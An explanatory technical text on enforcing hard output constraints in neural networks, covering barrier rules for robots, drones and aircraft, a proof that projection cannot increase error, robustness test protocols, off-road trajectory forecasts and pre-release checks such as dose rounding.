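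Suppose a robot is 0.5 m from a wall and has to stay at least 0.2 m away. Then h is the distance minus the margin, 0.3 m. If the robot drives towards the wall at speed v, h falls at the rate v, so the rule becomes

v ≤ α × h

With α = 2 per second, the robot may drive at up to 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 m/s. If its distance sensor can be wrong by 0.1 m, the wall may be only 0.4 m away. The robot must then use h = 0.2 m, which lowers its speed limit to 0.4 m/s.

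| Measured distance (m) | Speed limit, exact sensor (m/s) | Speed limit, error up to 0.1 m (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 (back away) |

A robot that always drives at the limit slows down smoothly and never uses up all its room. If it starts with 30 cm to spare, it has about 4 cm left after one second and about half a centimetre after two.

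The rule is linear in the speed, so a constraint layer can enforce it like any other linear inequality whose limit changes with the input.

### What the guarantee assumes

The speed rule guarantees safety only if the robot moves as the model predicts. In the example above, the model allows the speed to change instantly. A real robot that follows the limit has to brake at α × v, which is 1.2 m/s² at 0.6 m/s. The robot in the earlier example can brake at only 1 m/s², so it cannot follow the rule. The problem is worse at greater distances, since with 1 m to spare the rule permits 2 m/s, but the robot needs 2 m to stop from that speed. Developers can choose a smaller α or limit the top speed. With a top speed of 0.5 m/s and α = 2, the required braking never exceeds 1 m/s².

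If the network commands an acceleration a instead of a speed, developers can apply the same idea twice. They define a second function, B = αh − v, which measures how far the robot is below its speed limit, and require that B not fall too quickly either:

a ≤ k × B − α × v

Here k plays the same role for B as α does for h. With h = 0.3 m, α = 2, k = 4 and a speed of 0.4 m/s, B is 0.2 and the robot may hold its speed but not accelerate. At 0.6 m/s, B is zero and the robot has to brake at 1.2 m/s². The conflict with the brakes now shows up directly, because no acceleration satisfies both the rule and the braking limit.

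The mathematical guarantee also assumes that the rule holds at every moment, but a computer issues commands at intervals. A robot that starts 30 cm from the margin and holds 0.6 m/s for 0.1 s moves 6 cm closer. If a delay made it hold that speed for 0.6 s, it would travel 36 cm and end up 6 cm inside the margin.

Finally, the rule needs the machine's true state. *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* (Bae, Roh and Choi, 2025) notes that the guarantees of most such controllers assume access to this state, but a real machine has to infer it from measurements. A controller can allow for a bounded error in the inferred state, as in the table above, but someone has to supply the bound.

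Bae and colleagues train an observer, a program that estimates the state from sensor readings, together with a bound on its error. The observer runs a learned model of the machine and corrects the model's predictions whenever they differ from the sensor readings. They use HardNet's projection layer to enforce a mathematical condition on these corrections. If the condition holds, any initial error fades exponentially, and the remaining error is at most a fixed multiple of the largest disturbance in the inputs and measurements. For example, if the multiple for measurements is 2, the sensors are never off by more than 5 cm, and nothing else disturbs the system, the estimate ends up within 10 cm of the true value. A safety rule can then use this 10 cm bound as its sensor error.

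The condition holds exactly only for the learned model, and the machine's real behaviour may differ from the model's. The full result therefore also requires the model to be accurate enough. This moves the uncertainty from the sensor to the model, whose accuracy developers still have to test.

### Flying around an obstacle with unreliable motors

Oh and colleagues tested their SOC-Net layer on a simulated aircraft that had to reach a goal behind a ball-shaped obstacle. The network added a correction to a simple controller's acceleration command. On its own, the controller hit the obstacle from every test position.

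The barrier rule in this test allows for motor error of up to 20% of the size of the commanded acceleration, plus an outside disturbance of up to 0.5 m/s² in any direction. If the rule requires the aircraft to accelerate away from the obstacle at 2 m/s² or more, a command pointing straight away from the obstacle must be at least 3.125 m/s², since 0.8 × 3.125 − 0.5 = 2.

Sideways commands make the requirement stricter because the motor error can also turn the direction of the thrust. If the aircraft adds 5 m/s² sideways, the whole command grows to 5.9 m/s² and the possible error to 1.18 m/s². In the worst case, the aircraft would accelerate away at only about 1.45 m/s². The safety margin therefore depends on the length of the whole command, which makes the rule a second-order cone constraint.

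The simulation covered 100 starting positions, each with 102 versions of the motor errors and disturbances, including one that always pushed the aircraft towards the obstacle. The cost in the table combines distance from the goal, speed and control effort for runs without motor errors or disturbances.

| Controller | Cost | Flights that broke the barrier rule |
|---|---|---|
| Network without constraints | 127 | 100% |
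| Network with a penalty | 187 | 16% |
| SOC-Net | 168 | 0% |
| RAYEN | 169 | 0% |
| Πnet, 100 passes | 168 | 68% |
| Unconstrained network, corrected only in flight | 195 | 0% |
| Simple controller, corrected only in flight | 231 | 0% |

Training with the layer lowered the cost by 14% compared with adding an exact correction to the finished network. The unconstrained network had learned a route that ignored the obstacle, so the correction had to change the route repeatedly. The penalty network did worse than SOC-Net on both measures.

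An aircraft can break the barrier rule without hitting the obstacle, because the rule limits how fast the aircraft may approach and so applies long before contact. Πnet broke the rule in most flights, but only by tiny amounts, and no aircraft with a constraint layer came closer to the obstacle than 0.36 m.

Two assumptions limit what this result means for a real aircraft. Oh and colleagues prove that a permitted command always exists outside the obstacle, but their proof requires that the aircraft can accelerate away as hard as necessary. Real motors have a maximum thrust, and the required command could exceed it near the obstacle. SOC-Net cannot enforce a thrust limit together with the barrier rule, because the two rules are not separable. The proof that the aircraft stays safe also requires the barrier rule to hold continuously, but the simulation enforced it only when the controller issued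 a command, every 0.02 s. No collision occurred between commands in these tests.

### A wheeled robot with more rules than commands

A mobile robot usually has to obey many rules with few controls. Zhao and colleagues simulated a wheeled robot with two commands, speed and turning rate, that had to avoid three obstacles, stay inside a marked area and keep within the limits of its motors. Their CAffNet layer can handle cases like this, where there are more rules than commands, but HardNet cannot.

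The obstacles had straight edges. To be outside such an obstacle, the robot only has to be beyond one of its edges, and the relevant edge changes as the robot moves around it. Zhao and colleagues combined the edges into one smooth barrier function that slightly underestimates the robot's distance:

h = (1/κ) × ln(Σ exp(κhᵢ)) − ln(m)/κ

Here hᵢ is the distance beyond edge i, m is the number of edges, and κ sets how sharp the corners are. They used κ = 10, which keeps the robot up to about 14 cm further than necessary from an obstacle with four edges, with distances in metres. A larger κ would reduce this gap but make the function change more abruptly near the corners.

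In the example routes, both the penalty network and HardNet drove too fast near the start and hit obstacles, even though they had broken only 2.6% of the rules checked during testing. CAffNet broke none and arrived close to the goal. Its score on the objective being minimized was about twice as high as that of the other two, but their routes led through obstacles.

In this test's model, the robot can stop instantly. A robot that starts in a safe place can therefore satisfy every rule by standing still, so it always has a permitted action. It can also satisfy every rule without ever reaching its destination, which happened when Zhao and colleagues added their layer only after training. A heavy robot that needs half a metre to stop would need a rule that includes its speed.

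### A drone in a maze

*Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues, 2026) builds such a rule for a simulated drone in narrow mazes. A planner with a map covers the route with overlapping cells. Each cell is an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) that limits the drone's position and velocity together, so the drone must fly more slowly near a wall than in the middle of a corridor.

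If h measures how far inside the cell the drone is, with 1 at the centre and 0 at the edge, every command has to satisfy

next h ≥ (1 − β) × present h

where β is between 0 and 1. With β = 0.3, for example, a drone at h = 0.5 must still have an h of at least 0.35 after the next command. This is a barrier rule for a controller that acts in steps, every 0.1 s in this case. For the cells in the study, some acceleration always satisfies the rule while the drone is inside the cell. The cells also limit the velocity in a way that keeps the whole path between two commands clear of the walls. The planner switches to the next cell only when the drone's position and velocity already fit inside it.

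The permitted accelerations form an ellipse. The layer starts at the centre of the ellipse and moves towards the network's proposal in ten steps, each of which stays inside the ellipse. The resulting command is therefore always feasible, but stopping after ten steps may leave it short of the feasible command closest to the proposal.

The network receives much less information than the planner: 32 distance readings from a laser scanner, the drone's velocity, and the direction and reference speed for the next part of the route. Findeisen and colleagues trained it to copy a model predictive controller that had the map, using up to 83,000 of that controller's commands. They trained some networks through the layer and others without it, then flew each with the layer on and off. The table shows how many of 108 flights in six unfamiliar mazes reached the goal.

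| Training examples | Trained with layer, layer on | Trained with layer, layer off | Trained without layer, layer added | Trained without layer, no layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 102 | 78 | 60 | 90 |
| 20,000 | 90 | 54 | 102 | 90 |
| 83,000 | 96 | 72 | 102 | 102 |

Training through the layer helped considerably when there were few examples, but adding the layer afterwards worked slightly better when there were more. The 108 flights in each group came from only three training runs, so a difference as small as 96 against 102 may be chance. The second column shows more clearly that a network trained with the layer relies on it, since many flights failed to arrive when the researchers switched the layer off. Six of those flights hit a wall, all at the same bend and with the network from the same training run.

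The 60 arrivals in the first row illustrate how a layer can stop a machine from making progress. In one maze, the layer brought the drone to rest before a bend. Because the drone was not moving, the scanner returned the same readings, the network produced the same output, and the layer corrected it to zero each time. At this point, the network trained with the layer produced a similar forward acceleration but a slightly different sideways one. Because the ellipse links the two directions, this difference left enough forward acceleration for the drone to continue.

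Networks trained without the layer hit no walls in these 108 flights, even when they flew without it, so the safety benefit appeared only in harder tests. In 1,296 flights through 72 other mazes, the network with the fewest training examples hit a wall 18 times without the layer and never with it, but it also reached the goal less often with the layer. An untrained network hit a wall on every flight without the layer. With the layer, it hit no walls but never reached the goal. When Findeisen and colleagues made the network repeat an old proposal for another second, the drone hit a wall in more than half the flights without the layer. The layer prevented these collisions by checking the old proposal against the drone's current state every 0.1 s.

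Even when the network was trained on all the data, the layer changed about two fifths of its proposals. Most of those proposals would probably not have caused a crash, since the cells are smaller than the free space around them. A correction therefore means the proposal would have used up the drone's room too quickly, and a high correction rate can reflect cautious rules as well as a bad network.

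The guarantee holds only if the drone moves exactly as the model predicts. In a test with a sideways gust, some drones left their cell even though every command was feasible, and whether they reached the goal depended on the wind's direction. Unlike the aircraft rule, the drone rule does not account for disturbances.

The layer is probably fast enough to use on a real drone. Choosing a command took 22 microseconds on a laptop processor, about 1/36 of the time the model predictive controller needed. An earlier version of the network and layer also fit on a small microcontroller, taking up about 36 kilobytes. Findeisen and colleagues still have to test the system in real flight.

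### Planning a whole movement for a fleet

Another way to make sure that later steps are feasible is to plan them all at once. Grontas and colleagues applied Πnet to fleets of vehicles that have to move from one arrangement to another. The network receives the starting and final positions and proposes accelerations for every vehicle at every moment. Software then calculates the resulting speeds and positions:

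next speed = speed + Δt × acceleration

next position = position + Δt × speed + ½Δt² × acceleration

Here Δt is the time between two steps. The layer corrects the whole plan so that it obeys these equations, starts and ends in the right places, and stays within limits on position, speed, acceleration and jerk. A feasible plan contains a permitted action for every later step, so a vehicle that follows it exactly will always have a permitted action until the plan ends.

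This works only if a feasible plan exists. If a vehicle has to travel 10 m in 4 s and may not exceed 2 m/s, no plan can satisfy all the constraints. Πnet would then return a plan that obeys the equations of motion but breaks another constraint, because after a fixed number of passes its layer guarantees only the equality constraints.

The training loss can include goals for the whole fleet. Grontas and colleagues combined low effort, a preference for certain areas and good coverage of the space, and the computed paths changed accordingly. They also planned movements of up to 750 steps, with about 9,000 variables and constraints. The results are computed paths, presented mainly as pictures, so they show that the method can handle such problems but not how well real vehicles would follow the plans.

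The rules do not stop the vehicles from hitting one another. Two vehicles that swap places along a straight line can each follow a feasible path and still collide in the middle. Πnet can only enforce rules that define a convex set, and a rule that keeps two vehicles apart, like one for avoiding an obstacle, does not. A rule about pairs of vehicles would also prevent the layer from correcting each vehicle's path separately, and it relies on that separation to process many vehicles in parallel. Grontas and colleagues suggest that future work replace the rule with a series of convex approximations.

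### Forces and torques

Some limits on actions, such as the friction rule for a fingertip, concern only the present moment. In a simulated task, Oh and colleagues used a network to set the forces at four contact points under an object. Given a desired total force and torque, the network returned 12 numbers, three for each contact. The sideways force at each contact could be at most 0.6 times the pressing force.

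| Method | Test cases with a slipping contact | Largest violation (N) | Squared error in total force and torque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network without constraints | 31.5% | 0.51 | 0.0006 |
| Network with a penalty | 0.19% | 0.04 | 0.0023 |
| SOC-Net | 0% | 0 (apart from rounding) | 0.0026 |

The penalty worked well here, with violations in only about 8 of 4,096 cases. SOC-Net removed these violations, but its squared error was 11% larger than the penalty network's and about four times the unconstrained network's. Because the researchers had constructed every case so that permitted forces could produce the desired result exactly, the remaining error comes from the network and its training, not from a conflict between the task and the rules. For a robot hand, this error matters as much as the friction rule, because forces that never slip can still be too weak in total to hold the object.

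The friction coefficient also has to be accurate. If the surface is wet and the true value is 0.5, a sideways force of 6 N with a pressing force of 10 N satisfies the rule, but the object slips. Developers can set the coefficient lower than they expect it to be, which protects against slipping but makes the hand press harder.

When Tordesillas and colleagues tested RAYEN on a real four-legged robot, they also used limits of this kind, and the robot stayed within them. Torque limits can be exact on real hardware because they apply to the command itself, and the software has its exact value. A rule against falling would depend on the robot's sensors and a model of its motion.

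## Testing whether constraints make a model more robust

Researchers who call a constrained model more robust may mean that it avoids impossible outputs, has lower error on noisy or shifted inputs, or trains more reliably when there is little data. A model can gain one of these benefits without the others. In the haemophilia study, limits prevented most failed training runs on the smallest samples but did not make the typical network trained on those samples more accurate. In the shoulder experiment, the constraint almost eliminated impossible angles but increased the error.

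Results from other fields are also mixed. *Identification of state functions by physically-guided neural networks with physically-meaningful internal layers* (2020) penalized a network that models flow through a pipe for breaking mass conservation. The penalty sped up training but did not necessarily improve accuracy. *Hard-Constrained Deep Learning for Climate Downscaling* (2022) reports that hard constraints improved accuracy for networks that add fine detail to coarse climate data, while soft constraints could make training unstable.

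### Why projection cannot increase the error

If the feasible set C is convex and contains the true value, projecting an output onto C provably never increases the output's error, measured as Euclidean distance from the true value.

Let y be the raw output, z its projection and y* the true value. The proof first shows that

(y − z)·(y* − z) ≤ 0

If this product were positive, a small step from z towards y* would lead to a point closer to y than z is. That point would also be in C, because C is convex and contains both z and y*. But z is by definition the point of C nearest to y, so the product cannot be positive.

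Writing y − y* as (y − z) − (y* − z) and squaring gives

‖y − y*‖² = ‖y − z‖² + ‖z − y*‖² − 2(y − z)·(y* − z)

The last term, with its minus sign, is zero or positive. Therefore

‖z − y*‖² ≤ ‖y − y*‖² − ‖y − z‖²

Projection lowers the squared error by at least the square of the correction size.

Suppose a patient has a true EDV of 125 mL and a true ESV of 60 mL, and the model predicts 120 and 130 mL. The error is √(5² + 70²), or 70.2 mL. Projection changes the prediction to (125, 125), which lowers the error to 65.0 mL. The new prediction is still useless because it gives an ejection fraction of 0% when the true value is 52%.

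Projection can also have little effect on a model's average error, because it changes only infeasible outputs. If 1% of predictions are infeasible and projection reduces the error on each by 5 mL, the average error falls by 0.05 mL.

A similar argument shows that projecting two raw outputs, y and y′, onto the same convex set C never moves them further apart. An attacker who changes the input therefore cannot move the corrected output further than the raw output moves. But if both raw outputs are already feasible, projection leaves them unchanged and gives no protection.

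### When the result fails

Each row of this table breaks one condition of the proof, and the correction makes the error larger.

| Broken condition | True value | Raw output | Corrected output | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth is outside C: an unusually flexible shoulder, with a limit of 180° | 184° | 183° | 180° | 1° | 4° |
| C is not convex: a round obstacle with a radius of 1 m | 1.2 m left of its centre | 0.1 m right | 1 m right | 1.3 m | 2.2 m |
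| The error measure is different: only ESV counts, and the true EDV is 130 mL | ESV 128 mL | ESV 130 mL (EDV 120) | ESV 125 mL (EDV 125) | 2 mL | 3 mL |
| A wrong input moves C(x): a child's EDV cap falls from 120 to 70 mL | 100 mL | 95 mL | 70 mL | 5 mL | 30 mL |

A true law can exclude recorded values if the measurements contain errors. Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2023), in *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modelling the Rainfall-Runoff process*, studied models that predict river flow from rainfall. Water is conserved, but the recorded amounts may not balance because the rainfall and flow data contain errors. Forcing the models to balance them appeared to make the predictions slightly worse, which explained only a small part of the accuracy gap between deep-learning models and simpler hydrological ones.

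In the third row, the combined error for both volumes falls from 10.2 to 5.8 mL, as the proof requires, although the error in ESV rises. Developers therefore need to test the quantity that people will use. The review *Variational Autoencoders for Medical Image Segmentation* reports that Painchaud and colleagues' correction of heart outlines removes impossible shapes without lowering the Dice index. But the correction made the ejection fraction much less accurate for the method that produced the most invalid outlines.

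The last row shows the most serious problem for robustness, because noise or an attack can corrupt the measurement that sets the limit. The raw prediction in that row was nearly right, and the constraint caused most of the final error.

The proof also applies only to layers that output the nearest feasible point, so it does not cover Min and Azizan's HardNet layer when there are several rules.

### When the constraint changes training

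The proof compares one network's output before and after correction. Training through a constraint layer produces a different network, and the proof does not cover comparisons between different networks. *Enforcing Analytic Constraints in Neural-Networks Emulating Physical Systems* (2019) explains that gradients pass through the layer during training, so the final weights depend on the constraints. Penalties and constrained priors also change the weights. Because the weights changed, the error could rise in the shoulder experiment. If the true angles were all within the limits, projecting the ordinary model's predictions could not have increased its root-mean-square error.

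Applying constraints during training can help or harm a model. *Learning to Price Electricity for Optimal Demand Response* (2026) argues that training without constraints and projecting the outputs onto them afterwards can increase overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples closely but does worse on new ones. Training through the constraint layer lowered the cost of the simulated aircraft's flights. In the drone mazes, it helped most when there were few training examples. In one river-flow test, correcting the outputs after training gave better forecasts.

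### A test protocol

A fair test needs at least four models: an unconstrained network, the same network with its outputs clipped after training using the constraint layer's correction, a network trained with a penalty for breaking the constraints, and a network trained through the constraint layer. All the models should have the same backbone, training data and tuning effort, and developers should train each one several times from different random starts.

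| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Unconstrained network, with and without clipping | The effect of correcting the outputs, since the weights are identical |
| Clipped network and network trained through the layer | The effect of training through the layer, since both use the same correction |
| Unconstrained network and penalty network | The effect of the penalty on what the network learns |
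| Penalty network, with and without clipping | The effect of correcting the violations that the penalty leaves |
| Network trained through the layer, with the layer on and off | How much the network depends on the layer |

Bekele and D'Oria used all four kinds of model in their tests of constrained distributions, with matched backbones and training. They split their river-flow data by date, which tests forecasts on later periods. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints* (2025) compared unconstrained, penalty and projection networks on a chemical distillation problem with nine outputs and four linear rules. All three had the same architecture and training routine. The penalty network kept breaking the rules.

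A constrained network's advantage can be hard to interpret without a comparison to an unconstrained network whose outputs are clipped to the permitted values. Min and Azizan trained their networks to learn a function from inputs between −1.2 and 1.2, then tested them between −2 and 2, so 40% of the test range was new. HardNet, their constrained network, was far more accurate than the unconstrained one, but they did not report the unconstrained network's error after clipping. There was only one output, and its permitted values at each input formed an interval, so clipping could not have increased the error if the true function obeyed the constraints. It might have closed much of the gap.

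Developers should also train an unconstrained network that receives the limits as extra inputs. If it does as well as the constrained network on familiar data, the benefit on that data probably came from the information in the limits rather than from enforcing them.

They should then test every model under five conditions:

- **Normal inputs:** new cases from the same source as the training data.
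- **Noisy inputs:** the same cases with realistic sensor errors of several sizes. For input-dependent rules, developers should calculate the limits once from the clean inputs and once from the noisy ones, to separate errors in the prediction from errors in the limits.
- **Shifted inputs:** cases from a hospital, scanner, road or robot that the training data did not include.
- **Sparse data:** networks trained on small samples, such as 20, 60 and 120 patients. The results should include the share of failed training runs as well as the typical error.
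- **Adversarial inputs:** small changes chosen to cause the largest violation or error. The attacker should be able to change the measurements that set the limits.

A robustness test has to attack the complete model, including its constraint layer. Many attacks use gradients to find harmful changes to the input, but Schneider and Kuhn show that projection can suppress gradients. Such an attack may then fail even though a harmful change exists, so the model looks more robust than it is. Developers should also use attacks that need only the model's outputs.

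Tests on shifted inputs should include simple remedies that don't use constraints. Vallée reports that image-based diagnostic models commonly lose 0.05 to 0.15 in AUROC when researchers test them on outside data. AUROC is the probability that a model scores a random patient with a condition higher than one without it. Part of the loss can come from a different mix of patients or different labelling, which an output constraint would not fix. Vallée finds little direct evidence that combining self-supervised learning with physiological soft constraints works better than simpler methods, such as recalibrating a model for the new hospital.

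Developers should report the violation rate, error, calibration and correction size for each condition. They should count violations against the true limits where they know them, because limits calculated from a faulty sensor can be wrong. They should also report errors separately for corrected and uncorrected outputs, since an average over all outputs can hide a correction that makes rare cases worse.

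### Cars that leave the road

The best-known test of impossible predictions under distribution shift concerns cars. *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere* (Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues, 2021) tested three networks that predict a car's path over the next three seconds from a map and the previous two seconds of movement. In the original scenes, from Pittsburgh and Miami, at most 2% of the predictions left the road at any point, and more than 90% of those cases came from errors in the map of the drivable area.

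The researchers then bent the road ahead of the car by shifting each point on the map sideways by an amount that depended on how far ahead it was. This produced single turns, double turns and winding roads. For each scene and network, they searched for the alteration that put the largest share of the predicted path off the road.

A forecast can be feasible only if a car could follow the new road. The researchers therefore slowed the car wherever its recorded speed exceeded

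v_max = √(μgR)

Here μ is the friction coefficient (which they set at 0.7), g is the acceleration due to gravity, and R is the radius of the tightest bend. For a radius of 20 m, the limit is 11.7 m/s, or about 42 km/h.

| Model | Forecasts that left the road, original scenes | Forecasts that left the road, altered scenes |
|---|---|---|
| DATF | 2% | 82% |
| WIMP | 1% | 63% |
| LaneGCN | 1% | 66% |
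| Rule-based model | 0% | 0% |

The rule-based model follows the centre of the lane and respects the limits of a car's motion. Its result confirms that a feasible path existed in almost every altered scene, but not that the model would predict real drivers accurately, since people don't always follow the centre of a lane.

DATF did worst, although its training loss encourages forecasts that stay on the road. This is a clear example of a soft constraint failing under shift, but it is not evidence that the loss did harm, because the three networks differ in many ways.

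The percentages describe the worst alteration found for each scene, so they overestimate how often the networks would fail on an ordinary new road. But the researchers also searched maps of New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico for roads similar to the altered ones, and found real places where LaneGCN's forecasts left the road.

Bahari and colleagues suspect that the networks relied on the car's past movement. In most training examples, that movement showed where the car was going, so a network could forecast well while making little use of the map. When they trained LaneGCN further with altered scenes included, the share of forecasts that left the road fell from 66% to 46%, while its average error on the original scenes stayed at 1.35 m. This remedy used more varied data and no output constraint, so it is a useful baseline for constraint methods.

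Two of the researchers, Rahimi and Alahi, later tested a penalty in *A Multi-Loss Strategy for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (2024). They added each predicted point's distance outside the drivable area to the training loss. They applied the penalty to all six paths that a network predicted for a car. Ordinary training corrects only the path closest to the car's real movement, so the other five can leave the road without increasing the loss.

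They trained two networks, AutoBots and Wayformer, on two data sets. The table gives the networks' off-road scores. The score is zero if every path stays on the road and rises the farther paths go outside it.

| Network and data set | Original scenes, no penalty | Original scenes, penalty | Altered scenes, no penalty | Altered scenes, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoBots, nuScenes | 1.93 | 1.09 | 4.69 | 3.34 |
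| AutoBots, Argoverse 2 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 1.19 | 1.01 |
| Wayformer, nuScenes | 2.73 | 1.58 | 8.89 | 7.41 |
| Wayformer, Argoverse 2 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 4.16 | 1.69 |

The penalty lowered the violation score in every case, by 15% to 59% in the altered scenes. But every network trained with the penalty still scored worse in the altered scenes than the same network trained without it did in the original scenes.

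Average accuracy on the original scenes was about the same or slightly better with the penalty. Both papers give accuracy only for those scenes, so their evidence about shift covers impossible forecasts but not errors. Neither tests a hard constraint. The drivable area is usually not convex, so projection onto it could move a forecast to the wrong branch of a junction.

### Attacks and feasible errors

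An attack can cause a large error without producing an impossible output. *DTP-Attack* (2026) found that small, realistic changes to a vehicle's recorded path could make a network's forecast error about twice as large or more. Some changes made a network predict the wrong manoeuvre. If a network predicts that a car will turn left when it is going straight on, the predicted path can still stay on the road, so a rule against leaving the road would not catch the error.

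Restricting a model's outputs limits what an attacker can make it predict, but not necessarily how large the error is. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (2026) studied networks that replace slow simulations of heat and flow in nuclear systems. One of them builds its 15,908 outputs by combining 32 fixed patterns, so an attack can change only how much of each pattern is used. According to the paper, this restriction explains why attacks on that network stopped becoming more successful beyond a certain point.

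The restriction rules out many wrong outputs, but it doesn't limit the size of the errors that remain. In the paper's formula, the patterns are at right angles to one another and have unit length, so the overall change in the 15,908 outputs is exactly as large as the change in the 32 amounts. If a small change to the input changes those amounts a lot, it changes the outputs just as much. To be robust, the network also has to respond gradually to its inputs.

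Other methods, such as *TrajRS* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), address that sensitivity directly. *TrajRS* adapts randomised smoothing, which runs a model on many copies of an input with random noise added and combines the results, to forecasts of pedestrians' paths. It then calculates a radius within which changes to the input cannot move the combined forecast beyond a set bound. This guarantee restricts how far an output can move, unlike a feasibility guarantee, which restricts where it can be. A forecast that was wrong before an attack could satisfy both guarantees and still be wrong.

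A constraint has to match a shift in the data to reduce the errors that shift causes. *The Matching Principle* (2026) tested this by constraining a small image classifier's internal features rather than its outputs. On shifted images, the ordinary network scored 45.6%, a network with a projection chosen to match the shift scored 76.2%, and one with a projection that did not match scored 44.4%. The difference was large compared with the variation between five training runs. This suggests, but does not prove, that an output constraint will help most when the shift causes predictions that violate it. For example, keeping ejection fraction between 0 and 1 would not correct the errors caused by a new scanner that makes every heart look 10% larger.

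### Whether constraints hide failures

A doctor who sees an ejection fraction of −8% knows the measurement has failed. A constrained model might return 30% for the same scan, and the doctor might believe it. *Medical AI Encodes a "Feeling of Error"* (2026) calls this kind of problem "silent failure" in cancer imaging, where a network can produce an anatomically plausible but wrong outline, which may lead to a missed tumour or an unnecessary biopsy.

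Some hospital software uses impossible outputs as a warning. For example, the checking step in Mariscal-Harana and colleagues' heart-scan tool looks for missing slices in the middle of an outline. *A semi-automated quality assurance tool for cardiovascular magnetic resonance imaging* describes using plausibility checks to catch errors during routine work. If a constraint layer repaired each outline first, the outlines would pass these checks and staff would lose the warning.

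However, people do not reliably notice impossible outputs that are left uncorrected. *CTARR* (2024) found errors in a public collection of CT scans in which people had corrected outlines drawn by a network. Some of the marked regions were far from the organ they were supposed to show. The annotators had probably missed them, perhaps because they were looking only near the organ.

Software can correct an output and still keep the warning, which is the best reply to the objection. It can run the plausibility checks on the raw output, then store that output and the size of the correction with the final result. *BiasMix-Finance* (2026) does something similar for investment portfolios proposed by language models. It measures how much a solver changes each proposal to make it comply with the rules, and suggests telling users when the change is substantial.

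If the rules are right, the raw error is at least as large as the correction, because the true value is in C and the projection is the nearest point of C. A correction of 40 mL therefore means that the raw volumes were wrong by at least 40 mL in total distance, whether or not C is convex. A small correction does not show that the error is small, and a wrong prediction that is already feasible needs no correction. In the example with true volumes of (125, 60), the correction was only 7.1 mL, but the raw error was 70.2 mL.

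The signal is also weaker for a network trained through a projection layer. Many raw outputs lead to the same corrected output, so training may leave the raw output far outside C even when the final answer is good. For example, the drone network usually reached its goal even though the layer often changed its outputs. Developers can add a small penalty on the correction during training to keep raw outputs close to C. They also need to check on test data whether large corrections occur with large final errors.

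Even a signal that separates good cases from bad ones can produce too many false alarms. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) tested warnings based on the internal activity of OpenVLA, a model that controls robots from camera images and instructions. The warnings distinguished failures well in past recordings, but they went off 3.3 to 6.1 times per run on normal images. At that rate, a robot that does 100 normal tasks a day would trigger more than 300 false warnings a day. These warnings did not use correction size, but an alarm based on it could have the same problem.

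Acting on every warning can also do harm. In the cancer-imaging study, using signals from the output to detect and correct more failures raised the detection score by 20 points but lowered outline quality by 8 to 10 points on the Dice index. Some flagged outlines had been acceptable before the software changed them.

Reparameterisation does not show how far a prediction was corrected, because the network's raw numbers are not volumes or angles. For the heart formulas, developers could record how close ESV/EDV is to 1 as a warning sign, but a very weak heart also has a ratio near 1. Developers who want a separate warning can run an unconstrained network on the same scan and compare the results. If the unconstrained network predicts a negative ejection fraction and the constrained one predicts 30%, a cardiologist should look at the scan.

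## Checking the guarantee before release

A theorem about a constraint layer describes an exact mathematical function, but the product is a program that rounds numbers, stops loops after a fixed number of passes and sends its result to other software. Before release, developers need to show that the theorem's assumptions hold for every input the product accepts, and that the value that reaches the doctor or the motor is still feasible. If a network has no constraint layer, they have to find another way to prove that its outputs are feasible or rely on tests.

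### Auditing the assumptions

The most basic assumption is that C(x) is never empty. If the minimum of 40 mL per beat conflicts with another heart rule only for small children, tests on adults won't reveal the problem. If the cap on EDV is 2 mL per kilogram of body weight, developers can solve 2 × weight = 40 to find that the rules conflict below 20 kg. They can then correct the rules or make the software refuse patients below that weight.

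For HardNet, the layer of Min and Azizan, this check is simple. If A(x) has full row rank, the limited quantities can take any combination of values, so C(x) is empty only if some lower limit is above its upper limit. The rank itself needs more care. Consider these two rules:

y₁ + x·y₂ ≤ b₁

x·y₁ + y₂ ≤ b₂

At x = 1, both rules limit the same quantity, so the rank condition fails and HardNet's formula divides by zero. Random tests will almost never pick exactly x = 1. Nearby values also cause problems because they make the rules almost parallel. At x = 0.99, lowering the first quantity by 1 while holding the second fixed changes each output by about 50. Developers should calculate where the rank condition fails and keep the accepted inputs well away from those points.

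Developers using SOC-Net need to do a similar check to establish that the rules are separable for every input. Oh and colleagues show that if the rules are separable and each one can hold on its own, some output satisfies all of them, so developers can then check each rule individually.

Iterative layers such as Πnet also need enough passes. Grontas and colleagues set the number of passes separately for training and testing, so developers have to check which number the released program uses. In the heart example, four passes with a margin of 0.5 mL were enough to correct a raw violation of 10 mL, but one of 100 mL would still leave ESV about 3.2 mL above EDV. Developers can clip the raw outputs to a known range before the layer, then prove that the passes are sufficient for the worst case in that range.

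### Changes after the layer

The theorem covers only the layer's own output. Suppose the layer caps an insulin dose at 2.43 units, and the pump delivers doses in steps of 0.05 units. If the pump's software rounds to the nearest step, a dose of 2.43 becomes 2.45, which is above the cap. Rounding down instead gives 2.40, which is below it.

Rounding down works only for upper limits. A minimum dose requires rounding up, and if the dose has to be between 2.41 and 2.44, the pump has no permitted step. Rounding can also break an equality. Shares of 0.336, 0.336 and 0.328 add up to 1, but rounded to two decimals they add up to 1.01.

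Developers can avoid these problems by defining C(x) in terms of what the device can deliver, such as a whole number of steps. Using whole numbers also prevents floating-point rounding errors. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, 0.3 / 0.1 is slightly below 3, so a program that rounds a dose of 0.3 units down to a multiple of 0.1 may deliver 0.2 units.

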